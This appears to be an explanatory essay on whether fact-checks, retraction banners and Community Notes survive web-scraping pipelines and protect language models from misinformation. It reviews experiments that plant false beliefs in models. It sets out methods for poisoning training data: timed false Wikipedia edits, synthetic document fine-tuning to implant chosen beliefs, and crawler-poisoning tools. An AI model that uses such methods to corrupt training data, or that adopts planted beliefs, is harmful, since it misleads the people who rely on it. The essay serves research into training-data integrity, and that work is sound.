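# Does debunking on the web protect AI models trained on scraped misinformation?

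## What are web corrections, and how could they protect a language model?

A web correction is a published statement that a claim is false or unreliable. Fact-checkers, scientific journals, social platforms and ordinary users write corrections for human readers. Software also collects these pages in bulk, and AI companies train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on the text. When a false claim enters that text, its correction may enter too and teach the model that the claim is false. Whether this happens depends partly on the form of the correction, and a single claim can be corrected in several forms.

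### One false claim and its corrections

In July 2020 a group called America's Frontline Doctors held a press conference outside the US Supreme Court. One speaker, the Houston pediatrician Stella Immanuel, claimed that the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine, taken with zinc and an antibiotic, cured COVID-19. Millions of people watched or shared a video of the event. In *Fact-checking a video of doctors talking about coronavirus, hydroxychloroquine*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Funke, Greenberg and Austin (2020) rated the claim False. They pointed out that COVID-19 had no known cure and that the US Food and Drug Administration had revoked its emergency authorisation for the drug the month before.

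When the singer Madonna posted the video, Instagram blurred it, labelled it "false information" and then removed it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Instagram deletes Madonna’s post that spread COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2020). Twitter, Facebook and YouTube also removed copies, though Funke and colleagues still found several clips circulating on Facebook.

Enthusiasm for the drug began with a March 2020 French study of 36 patients, Gautret and colleagues' *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (2020). Its publisher, Elsevier, retracted it only in December 2024. By then it was the most cited retracted COVID-19 paper, according to Greenfield's *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine* (2024). The paper remains on the journal's website under a "Retracted" watermark, as ABC30 reported in *Study retracted years after popularizing controversial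 COVID-19 treatment*. PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, now puts "RETRACTED:" before the title. The abstract still ends with the original conclusion that the drug reduces the amount of virus, and the explanation of the retraction comes after it. The journal also published the *Retraction notice to "Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19"* (2024) separately.

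Elsevier's reasons concerned ethics and method. It could not confirm that the researchers had ethical approval before they recruited patients, and three of the authors had raised concerns about how the paper presented its results. Five other authors disputed the grounds. Elsevier did not rule on whether hydroxychloroquine works, so a reader of the notice learns that one study is unreliable but not that the claim is false.

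Users of X, formerly Twitter, can also correct posts through Community Notes, which X launched globally in December 2022. Registered contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note under the post only if raters with differing views find it helpful. In November 2023 a contributor added a note to a post about a different, withdrawn hydroxychloroquine study, with links to randomised trials that had found no benefit. The Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) shows that the note gained "helpful" status after three and a half hours and lost it about five hours later.

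For a language model, the most useful way to sort corrections is by where they appear. An attached warning is on the same page as the false claim, such as Instagram's label, the journal's watermark, PubMed's "RETRACTED:", or a Community Note under a post. A separate rebuttal is its own document, such as the PolitiFact article or the stand-alone retraction notice. Psychologists make much the same distinction for human readers. *Debriefing works*, a study of how to undo the effects of fake news, distinguishes debunkings that people read after a falsehood from warnings that come with it.

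Some corrections appear with the claim they correct in one copy and without it in another. The archived copy of the 2023 note is a separate page without the post, and it opens by describing "the study in the article" as withdrawn, without identifying the article. Deletion fits neither category because it leaves no text to learn from.

### What corrections do for people

The idea that corrections might protect models comes from their decent but uneven record with people. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), a review of 588 peer-reviewed publications, found that labels and corrective information were the two most recommended remedies. *Fact-checking works* (Maldita.es, 2024) reports that fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false content by 27.6% on average and the intention to share it by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and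 16.7%. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the result.

Brandtzaeg, Alvestad, Kunst and colleagues (2026) give a more detached summary in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 empirical studies from 2022 to 2025. They rated the effect of both professional and community fact-checking as moderate. The effects were often short-lived, and few of the studies followed people for long. Corrections rarely seem to strengthen the false belief. The larger difficulty was getting corrections to the right readers in time, and many Community Notes never appear because they fail to win support from people with different viewpoints. Most of this evidence comes from X and the United States.

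Once a reader sees a correction, it may matter little who wrote it. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with about a hundred X users, found that expert fact-checks and Community Notes lowered confidence in false claims by similar amounts, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

How much a community note slows the spread of a misleading post depends heavily on its timing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) reports that in X's own test, notes cut likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25–34%. But *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites evidence that notes attached within 12 hours of a post roughly halved its reposts, while notes attached after 47 hours did almost nothing. The overall effect on spread is also disputed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points to one research team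 that first reported a 61% reduction and later found no effect on engagement.

Most falsehoods get no note. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, examined false election claims on X before the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found that 93.1% had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The midterms were also the first nationwide US elections since Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced professional fact-checking in the country with its own Community Notes, as Mantzarlis (2026) observes in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. Labelling only some posts may also do some harm. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes an "implied truth effect", in which readers who see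 labels on some posts find the unlabelled ones more credible.

Corrections can wear off even when people read them. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes the continued-influence effect, in which information that has been explicitly retracted still shapes people's memory and reasoning. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives one explanation, which is that people store a denied claim as the claim plus a tag meaning "not". Over time they can lose the tag but keep the claim and a feeling of having heard it before.

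### How a language model takes in text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the model learns to predict the words of a retracted abstract's conclusion in the same way as a line from a good textbook.

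Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and researchers use it to control what a model reads about a particular claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a variant called synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated a chosen false claim as true. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models see most falsehoods on the web far less often than this, and not all at once at the end of training, so such experiments are better evidence of what a model can absorb than of what it typically absorbs.

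Training data also end at a knowledge cutoff, and a model has seen little or nothing from after that date. A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 may have been trained on the French hydroxychloroquine study and four years of papers citing it, but it cannot have been trained on the later retraction. Some models decline to answer some questions about events after their cutoff. In one of Slocum and colleagues' tests on such events, the unmodified Llama declined about half the time, on the ground that the event was too recent.

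Retrieval can give a model information published after its training cutoff. The software around the model fetches documents, for instance through a web search, and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a retrieved correction can affect the current answer but not later conversations unless the software fetches it again.

### What it means for a model to "believe" a claim

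"Belief" here means a measured tendency to assert a claim, use it and defend it. It implies nothing about consciousness. The simplest test is to ask the model about the claim directly, but a model can repeat a claim without relying on it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues also tested indirectly. One of their false claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentions the claim, but a model that relies on it should answer each one differently.

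They then challenged the claim in three ways. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage built on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a milder challenge. The researchers presented the claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and counted how often the model stood by it. In most of these tests another language model grades the answers, and Slocum and colleagues set aside those too ambiguous to grade.

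They also tested the model with probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the falsehoods trained into the model as true. Stricter probes, built to catch planted claims, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

These tests can disagree. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single score for belief would hide this difference, and a model that answers a direct question correctly may still use the false claim in other tasks.

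A finer instrument skips the model's written answer and reads off the probabilities behind it. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of false text slipped into continued pretraining, defines belief as a difference of logarithms:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive difference in log-probability means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative difference means the reverse. Suppose a model is asked whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 and gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2. The difference in log-probability is about 1.1. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, the difference falls to 0.25, but a test that recorded only the likeliest answer would miss the change because that answer is still "no". For an answer of several tokens, the method adds up the log-probabilities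 of each token, which tends to penalise long answers, so it works best for short ones.

### Three routes to protection

A correction could protect a model by keeping the false page out of the training data. It might prompt the author or the platform to take the page down before anyone collects it. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* summarises studies which found that Community Notes make authors more likely to delete their posts. Or a developer might use fact-checks and retraction notices as a list of pages to drop. Either way, someone has to match the correction to the page and to its copies and paraphrases before training starts. Removal stops the model from learning the falsehood from that page, but doesn't teach it that the claim is false. A developer who dropped PubMed's record of the French study would throw out the retraction along with the abstract.

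A second possibility is that the claim and its correction both stay in the training data, and the model learns from the correction that the claim is false. The correction may not reach the training text, however, because the software that turns web pages into plain text discards much of what surrounds an article. If the correction is a warning attached to the claim, the model must connect the two well enough to treat the claim as doubtful even when the warning is absent. Experiments with disclaimers test whether this happens. A separate rebuttal has to compete with all the pages that repeat the claim without comment. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that the version a model adopts depends on how often each one appears or how trustworthy its source looks. With either kind of correction, the model must also apply what it learned in indirect tasks, as well as when asked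 about the claim directly.

Finally, the model might read the correction while it answers. This can work even when the correction was published after the model's knowledge cutoff, but only if the search finds it, the software passes it to the model along with the claim it corrects, and the model gives it more weight than what it learned in training.

That last condition matters because a claim that a model has only read in its prompt is easier to dislodge than one it was trained on. When Slocum and colleagues only stated a false claim in the prompt, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged, whereas claims trained in through documents mostly survived such challenges. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap even for a model trained specifically to accept facts supplied in its prompt. This is reassuring when the falsehood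 is in the prompt, but a true correction there may have to overcome a false belief in the weights. In the four-turn debates, models with a trained-in falsehood often kept to it and tried to win their opponent over. A retrieved fact-check with a named source might fare better than an opponent's arguments.

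## Does the correction survive the trip from web page to training text?

A model can learn from a correction during training only if the correction reaches the training text. A crawler downloads the page, an extractor turns its code into plain text, and other programs remove duplicates and pages that look poorly written. Engineers built these tools to gather readable text cheaply from billions of pages. None of them checks whether a claim and its correction stay together, so any of them can drop the correction and keep the claim.

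Many open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved regular snapshots of the web since 2008. The leading AI companies, some of which run their own crawlers, publish little about how they process web pages, so most of the evidence concerns open datasets. Commercial datasets may preserve corrections better or worse.

### Which pages crawlers may visit

Websites can ask crawlers to stay away, usually in a file named robots.txt. The file lists crawlers and the parts of the site each should avoid, but compliance is voluntary.

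*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) checked these files for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. As of May 2025, among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no valid file, which generally leaves crawlers free to visit. Counting every working site, the shares were about 58% and 7%.

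The gap has grown quickly. Archived robots.txt files show that only 23% of reputable sites blocked an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% then to 9.2% in May 2025. By that point, 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. If crawlers obey these files, newer snapshots will contain less and less of the reporting that corrects false claims, while most misinformation sites stay open to crawling.

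That condition may well not hold, and the study has other limits. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recorded what sites asked of crawlers but did not check whether crawlers complied. They cite earlier work finding that the major AI crawlers mostly do, but in June 2024 the press reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring robots.txt files. The next month, 26 reputable sites in the sample banned its crawler. The study also covers news sites in general, so it doesn't show how many fact-checks are off limits to crawlers.

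A robots.txt file also doesn't show whether a site has licensed its content to AI companies. A newspaper can block every AI crawler and still sell its archive to an AI company. Adding a new rule doesn't affect pages that crawlers collected earlier, or copies on other sites.

Some sites also refuse to send pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file allows. The researchers tested this by requesting home pages while posing as two crawlers associated with the AI company Anthropic. Reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot at similar rates (24.8% and 25.6%), but reputable sites refused Anthropic-AI more often (18.0% compared with 10.2%). The difference in access between the two groups may therefore be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

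### What the crawler saves

When someone opens a web page, the browser receives HTML code and then runs scripts, small programs that can add text to the page. Archives such as Common Crawl typically store only the raw HTML, as Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Dripper*, a paper about text extraction. If a script adds a warning label, the saved copy contains the article without the label. A crawler with no account will also miss labels that a platform shows only to logged-in users.

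A crawler can miss a fact-check label that loads through a script or appears only after login. This follows from how web pages work, but nobody seems to have counted how many labels it affects. Often the script or login screen hides the false post too, so neither reaches the training text. AI companies' own crawlers may also run scripts, which could let them save some of these labels. A label is most likely to be lost when it is on a different site from the claim. If Facebook labels a link to a false article, the label is on Facebook, and the article itself has no warning for a crawler to save.

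### Old snapshots and stale copies

Even a correction in plain HTML can come too late. The French hydroxychloroquine study was online for more than four years before it was retracted, and any snapshot of the journal's page from that period still shows the study without a notice.

Training datasets usually take Wikipedia's text from official snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an editor removes a false sentence from the live article even an hour after a snapshot, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, with no notice that it was false.

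*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined whether someone could exploit this. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Over 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers conservatively estimated that well-timed false edits could enter the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2%. They made no false edits and noted that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below these rates.

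Outdated text also reaches datasets without any attacker. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. To estimate which month's versions each model had learned best, they measured its perplexity on every version. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. RedPajama, an open model, had a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on the versions from mid-2019.

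The researchers then searched the training data. Over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came through Common Crawl, where even recent snapshots contain old text because other websites copy articles and don't update them. The developers of another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles still got in from other sites.

Developers can counter this by repeating the version they want. The Pile, an older dataset, included a March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times, and models trained on it knew that month's versions best. When developers removed the repeats, models knew an earlier version best. Most Wikipedia edits update or add to an article, so these results are about old text in general, not corrected falsehoods specifically.

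Revised medical reviews are a closer parallel to corrections. The research organisation Cochrane reviews the evidence on medical questions and sometimes reverses its conclusions when new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 512 questions on which Cochrane's conclusion had changed. They also searched Dolma, the open dataset behind the OLMo models, for the titles of Cochrane reviews. Titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones, presumably because other pages have had longer to mention them.

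It is less clear that this leads models to give outdated answers. Eight models chose the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, or not enough information) would do so about a third of the time. OLMo 2, the model whose data Vladika and colleagues searched, scored slightly higher against the latest verdicts than against the old ones.

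### Turning the page into text

Most of the code in a saved page has nothing to do with the article. Extractors try to keep the main content and discard boilerplate such as menus, adverts and footers. Warning banners are hard to classify because they are about the article but often look like boilerplate.

Three extractors are especially common in open datasets. JusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of links and its share of very common words such as "the". Trafilatura applies a longer set of hand-written rules and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse uses simple rules about HTML tags and is built for speed.

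The three extractors produce quite different results. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three on the same Common Crawl pages and applied the same deduplication and quality filters to the output. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. On about 27% of the domains they examined, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages. A fact-checker's site could therefore be well represented in one dataset and nearly absent from another because their developers chose different extractors.

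Li and colleagues compared whole pages and did not look for notices inside them. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether retraction banners, fact-check labels or Community Notes survive extraction. The claim that many of them disappear is an inference from the extractors' rules.

jusText would probably treat a one-line banner linking to a retraction notice as boilerplate, because the banner is short and consists largely of link text. The extractor that Liu and colleagues built deletes several kinds of HTML element before it reads any text, including page headers, sidebars, scripts and hidden elements. It would delete any warning placed in one of these.

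Their extractor then uses a small language model, trained on about 986,000 pages labelled by a larger model, to sort the remaining blocks into "main" and "other". The larger model was instructed to mark doubtful blocks as "other", along with anything describing the "state of the content carrier", such as publication times and view counts. A retraction notice arguably describes the state of an article, so it could be marked "other". But the instructions make an exception for details without which the core theme would be incomplete, so a careful model might keep the notice.

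Other work separates main content from boilerplate in much the same way. *ReScraper* (2026) grades extractors using instructions that classify headers, sidebars and cookie notices as boilerplate, and user comments as main content only on discussion pages. By that standard, a good extractor would discard a reader's correction under a news article. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) tested a prompt instructing a language model to leave out "Disclaimers or cookie notices". The prompt was a baseline for comparison, not part of a known training pipeline, but it shows that an engineer can easily treat a disclaimer as boilerplate.

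Running even a small model on every page takes a lot of compute, and a shortcut that avoids this could also lose retraction banners. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortcut for Common Crawl's roughly 300 billion pages. The method groups pages that share a template, runs the model on one representative page from each group, and turns the model's choices into rules for the rest. Most of a journal's articles have no retraction banner, so the representative page probably won't have one either. The rules would then be based on a page with no banner for the model to classify.

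Losing a correction notice would hardly change an extractor's score on standard benchmarks, which compare the extracted text with the main content that human annotators marked. A ten-word notice is 0.2% of a 5,000-word paper. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where a perfect score is 1, their extractor scored 0.88, trafilatura 0.64, resiliparse 0.63 and jusText 0.48. Developers have good reason to prefer the higher-scoring tool. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on text from the newer kind of extractor scored about one percentage point higher across 13 tests than one trained on trafilatura's. But an extractor that removes boilerplate more thoroughly could also remove more warnings.

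Corrections in the text itself are more likely to survive. PubMed's "RETRACTED:" label should survive wherever the extractor keeps the title. A separate rebuttal, such as PolitiFact's article, is the main content of its own page, so extraction is much less likely to remove it, though a verdict that appears only as an image leaves no text. Separate rebuttals are more likely to be lost at the crawling stage, because many reputable publishers now block AI crawlers.

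### Removing duplicates and low-quality pages

The same article can appear in an archive many times, and developers usually delete the extra copies. Exact deduplication removes identical texts, while fuzzy deduplication also removes near-identical ones. A retraction notice may add only a line to an article, so a fuzzy method will probably treat the versions with and without it as duplicates. The notice then survives only if the program keeps the later version.

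Developers rarely consider corrections when choosing the order in which to process web snapshots, but the order can help corrections survive. *RedPajama* (2024) describes processing the snapshots for RedPajama-V2 from newest to oldest, which favours the latest copy of a page. Starting with the oldest snapshot would favour the uncorrected copy.

Deduplication can also remove the notice alone. The developers of C4, a widely used dataset from 2019, deleted all but one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Publishers often use standard wording for retractions. If a standard notice ran to three sentences, this rule could remove it from every retracted article except one and leave the articles' unique text in place. This too is an inference that nobody seems to have checked.

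In practice, deduplication misses some copies. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4 that differed only in their spacing, and exact duplicates in RedPajama's Common Crawl text. Old versions of a page can therefore remain in the training text alongside the new one, even when the developers meant to keep a single copy.

Many pipelines apply a quality filter last. The one in Li and colleagues' main experiments scored pages with a simple classifier and kept roughly the top 11%. Such filters respond to how a text reads, so a fluent but false page can score well.

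*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves faulty code. A standard code filter kept 93.6% of it, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the samples. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The researchers' copy of the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large open dataset, kept only 3.0% of those pages. When they searched two of the crawls in FineWeb itself, they found one of the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured. The filters could remove text that looked odd, but they did not separate faulty code from sound code.

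Short corrections may be less likely than long falsehoods to make it into training text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that only 58% of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures yield at least 500 characters of text with trafilatura. That threshold is specific to the study, but training pipelines often set a minimum length too. A Community Note on its own page is usually shorter than 500 characters, and so are some retraction notices.

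### Ten copies of one retracted article

An example with invented numbers shows how these losses combine. Suppose an archive holds ten copies of a retracted article:

- Four are captures of the journal's page from before the retraction.
- Three are captures of the same page from afterwards. All three have a banner, and the newest also has "RETRACTED:" in the title.
- Two are identical reposts on blogs, both from before the retraction.
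- One is on a university's website, where a script adds a warning when the page loads.

A person with a browser would see a warning on four of the ten copies. The crawler saves only three of the warnings, because it doesn't run the university's script. The extractor then drops the banners but keeps the titles, so only one copy still has a warning.

Deduplication merges the seven journal captures into one document and the two reposts into another. The university's copy has a different layout and stays separate. The quality filter then rejects the remaining repost because the blog is cluttered.

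| Stage (all numbers invented) | Documents left | With a warning, if the newest copy stays | With a warning, if the oldest copy stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a reader's browser | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| In the saved HTML | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| After text extraction | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After deduplication | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After quality filtering | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the program kept one of the seven journal captures at random, it would have a one in seven chance of keeping the one with a warning. An extractor that preserved banners would raise this to three in seven, but would not help if the program always kept the oldest copy. Even in the best case, one of the two remaining documents presents the article as sound.

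### Corrections missing from real datasets

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) comes closest to a real count. Gracia searched four public training datasets for passages and papers that had received one of three kinds of official correction: corrigenda to European Union laws, verified errata to internet technical standards, and retractions of scientific papers.

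Retracted papers provide the most direct evidence. Of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, about 12,200 were in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Information about retractions was easy to get. OpenAlex, an open index of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in a separate sample.

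The legal dataset contained EU laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. Of the 2,082 errors that the search could test, 95.5% were still in the dataset. Some of these matter in practice. For example, the original French text of a directive on working time in road transport requires employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two.

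The rates in general web text were much lower. In a sample of FineWeb, Gracia found the faulty wording of 60 of 2,321 errata on pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported. For only two of those 60 did the corrected wording also appear on a later page. These counts are minimums, partly because the sample was a small fraction of FineWeb. The count of 60 falls to two if the correction is dated from each erratum's last update instead of from the report.

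The study warrants some caution because an AI model did nearly all of the reading and classifying, several of the study's own quality checks failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. The study also does not cover banners or extractors. peS2o contains papers rather than web pages, and the legal dataset contains laws as first published, so both probably lacked the corrections from the start.

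A model trained on a dataset that lacks corrections won't necessarily repeat the errors. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrected errors in EU law. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither the faulty nor the corrected version, and 45% of the remaining answers gave the faulty one. But a model trained on a collection that includes the legal dataset preferred the faulty passages no more often than the model it was built from, so the errors may have come from elsewhere.

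The models mostly seemed unable to tell which version was current. When they saw both passages, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage also carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Those labels were in the prompt, and Gracia did not test their effect in training text.

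## If the warning is in the training text, does the model heed it?

In Gracia's test, models made good use of labels they could read while answering. A warning in the training text must instead affect answers the model gives later, when the warning is no longer in view. In an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that taught false claims, each with a notice at the top marking it as false. The notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones.

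### Planting a claim

Slocum and colleagues were studying how deeply synthetic document fine-tuning plants beliefs in a model, not how models handle misinformation. AI safety researchers use this method to give a model a belief of their choosing, for example that nobody is testing it. Anthropic also uses it to train its Claude models, with documents that reflect the company's written principles for them. Slocum and colleagues tested notices because a future model might realise that its training documents were fake and ignore them, so a notice that failed to prevent the belief was a good result for them. They also refined their method until it planted beliefs as strongly as they could manage, which made the beliefs harder for a notice to prevent than those planted by most web pages would be.

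For each claim, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description included a fictitious discoverer, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The 40,000 documents for one claim averaged about 500 tokens each, or roughly 20 million tokens in total, and cost about $80 to produce.

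The researchers planted 24 claims, usually one per model, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Class | Claims | Example of a planted claim | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island, between the North and South Islands | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
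| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | It sounds plausible, but technical knowledge contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution (they rejected it) | Some news reports contradict it |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 (the uprising overthrew it) | Nothing contradicts it |

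These classes are rough, but they track how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training. On most of the researchers' measures, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claims later took hold.

Adding the 40,000 ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a short, meaningless tag kept the model from bringing up the planted claim in unrelated conversations. The model could read the tag but did not learn to produce it. With both additions, the model tended to raise the subject only after seeing the tag, but it believed the claim about as strongly as before. So text at the top of a document can change when a model mentions a claim, with little effect on whether the model believes it.

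### Repeating a claim and relying on it

A warning might stop a model from repeating a claim but not from relying on it elsewhere, or the reverse, so the indirect tasks and challenges described earlier, such as the smart oven and the four-turn debate, matter here.

The model trained on the Kansas claim still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, when Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just learned something false. A copy of Llama that was given the claim only in its prompt correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

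In one of the harder tests, the model sees the full true account beside the full false one and has to say which is more likely. Planted claims in the egregious class did poorly on this test, even though models often repeated them when asked simple questions. Another test checks whether the model is only pretending to believe a claim, using situations where a wrong answer would harm someone. In these situations, a model that the researchers had only told to pretend gave up many of the subtle claims and false news events, while the trained model mostly kept to them.

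More reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference either. The researchers tested this by planting six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and encouraging it to look for contradictions. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Contrary evidence from a web search had a much larger effect. When a simulated search returned the full true account, the trained models' belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account raised the original Llama's belief by about as much. The models seem to have deferred to whatever the search returned, so searching helps only if it finds the correction instead of the falsehood.

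Even these tests may not establish that a model believes a planted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) praises the study as an example of how to check whether a model has adopted such a claim, but warns that a model trained this way may still be playing a role, or may hold the claim only in some contexts.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found a much wider gap between repeating a false claim and using it. The researchers trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then tested the models with a game. In each game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a simple program used the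 answers to choose one of eight cities. The program chose the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same training with true statements.

The training text was very different from that in the first study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Tian and Rizoiu used bare statements, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents full of reasons and consequences. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents less varied but kept the number at 40,000, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it used the claim less in indirect tasks. A hoax that spreads by copy and paste may therefore teach a model a sentence to repeat, whereas a false story backed by many different articles may change how the model reasons. A test of warnings that uses only direct questions would miss part of the damage.

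### A notice on every document

The simplest notice was a single sentence at the top of each document. It identified the document as synthetic text, placed in training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were false.

Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims. For the more plausible classes, Slocum and colleagues report "little to no impact", though they add that such notices weaken belief to some degree. A model trained on documents with a notice still came to believe most of the claims that a person might plausibly fall for.

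When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. The experiment does not show whether the model learned the claims without using this ability during training or learned them despite using it.

The notice did not reduce belief outside the egregious class, even when it was harder to overlook. The researchers compared the plain sentence with a more eye-catching one, which called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and with a preamble of several sentences that listed the false parts.

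Another possibility was that an assistant model is more critical of conversations than of documents. To check, the researchers rewrote the training material as conversations between a user and an assistant, and trained the model on both sides' messages. They put the notice at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It worked slightly better in the user's message, but in both positions it lowered belief only in egregious claims.

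They also tried teaching the model about the technique in general, instead of giving it specific warnings. Before planting a claim, they trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how researchers use synthetic documents to plant false beliefs. In a second version, they put the post itself in the prompt of a model that had already learned the claim. Neither approach weakened the planted beliefs.

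The documents looked fake even without a notice. The original Llama rated most of them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried a notice, so the notice may have added little to what the model could already detect. A warning on an ordinary web page, where nothing else looks wrong, would carry more information, and a model might learn more from it. However, the model had also failed to discount the documents for looking fake. After training, it even rated documents about its planted claim as more realistic than before, and for some of the plausible claims, it rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

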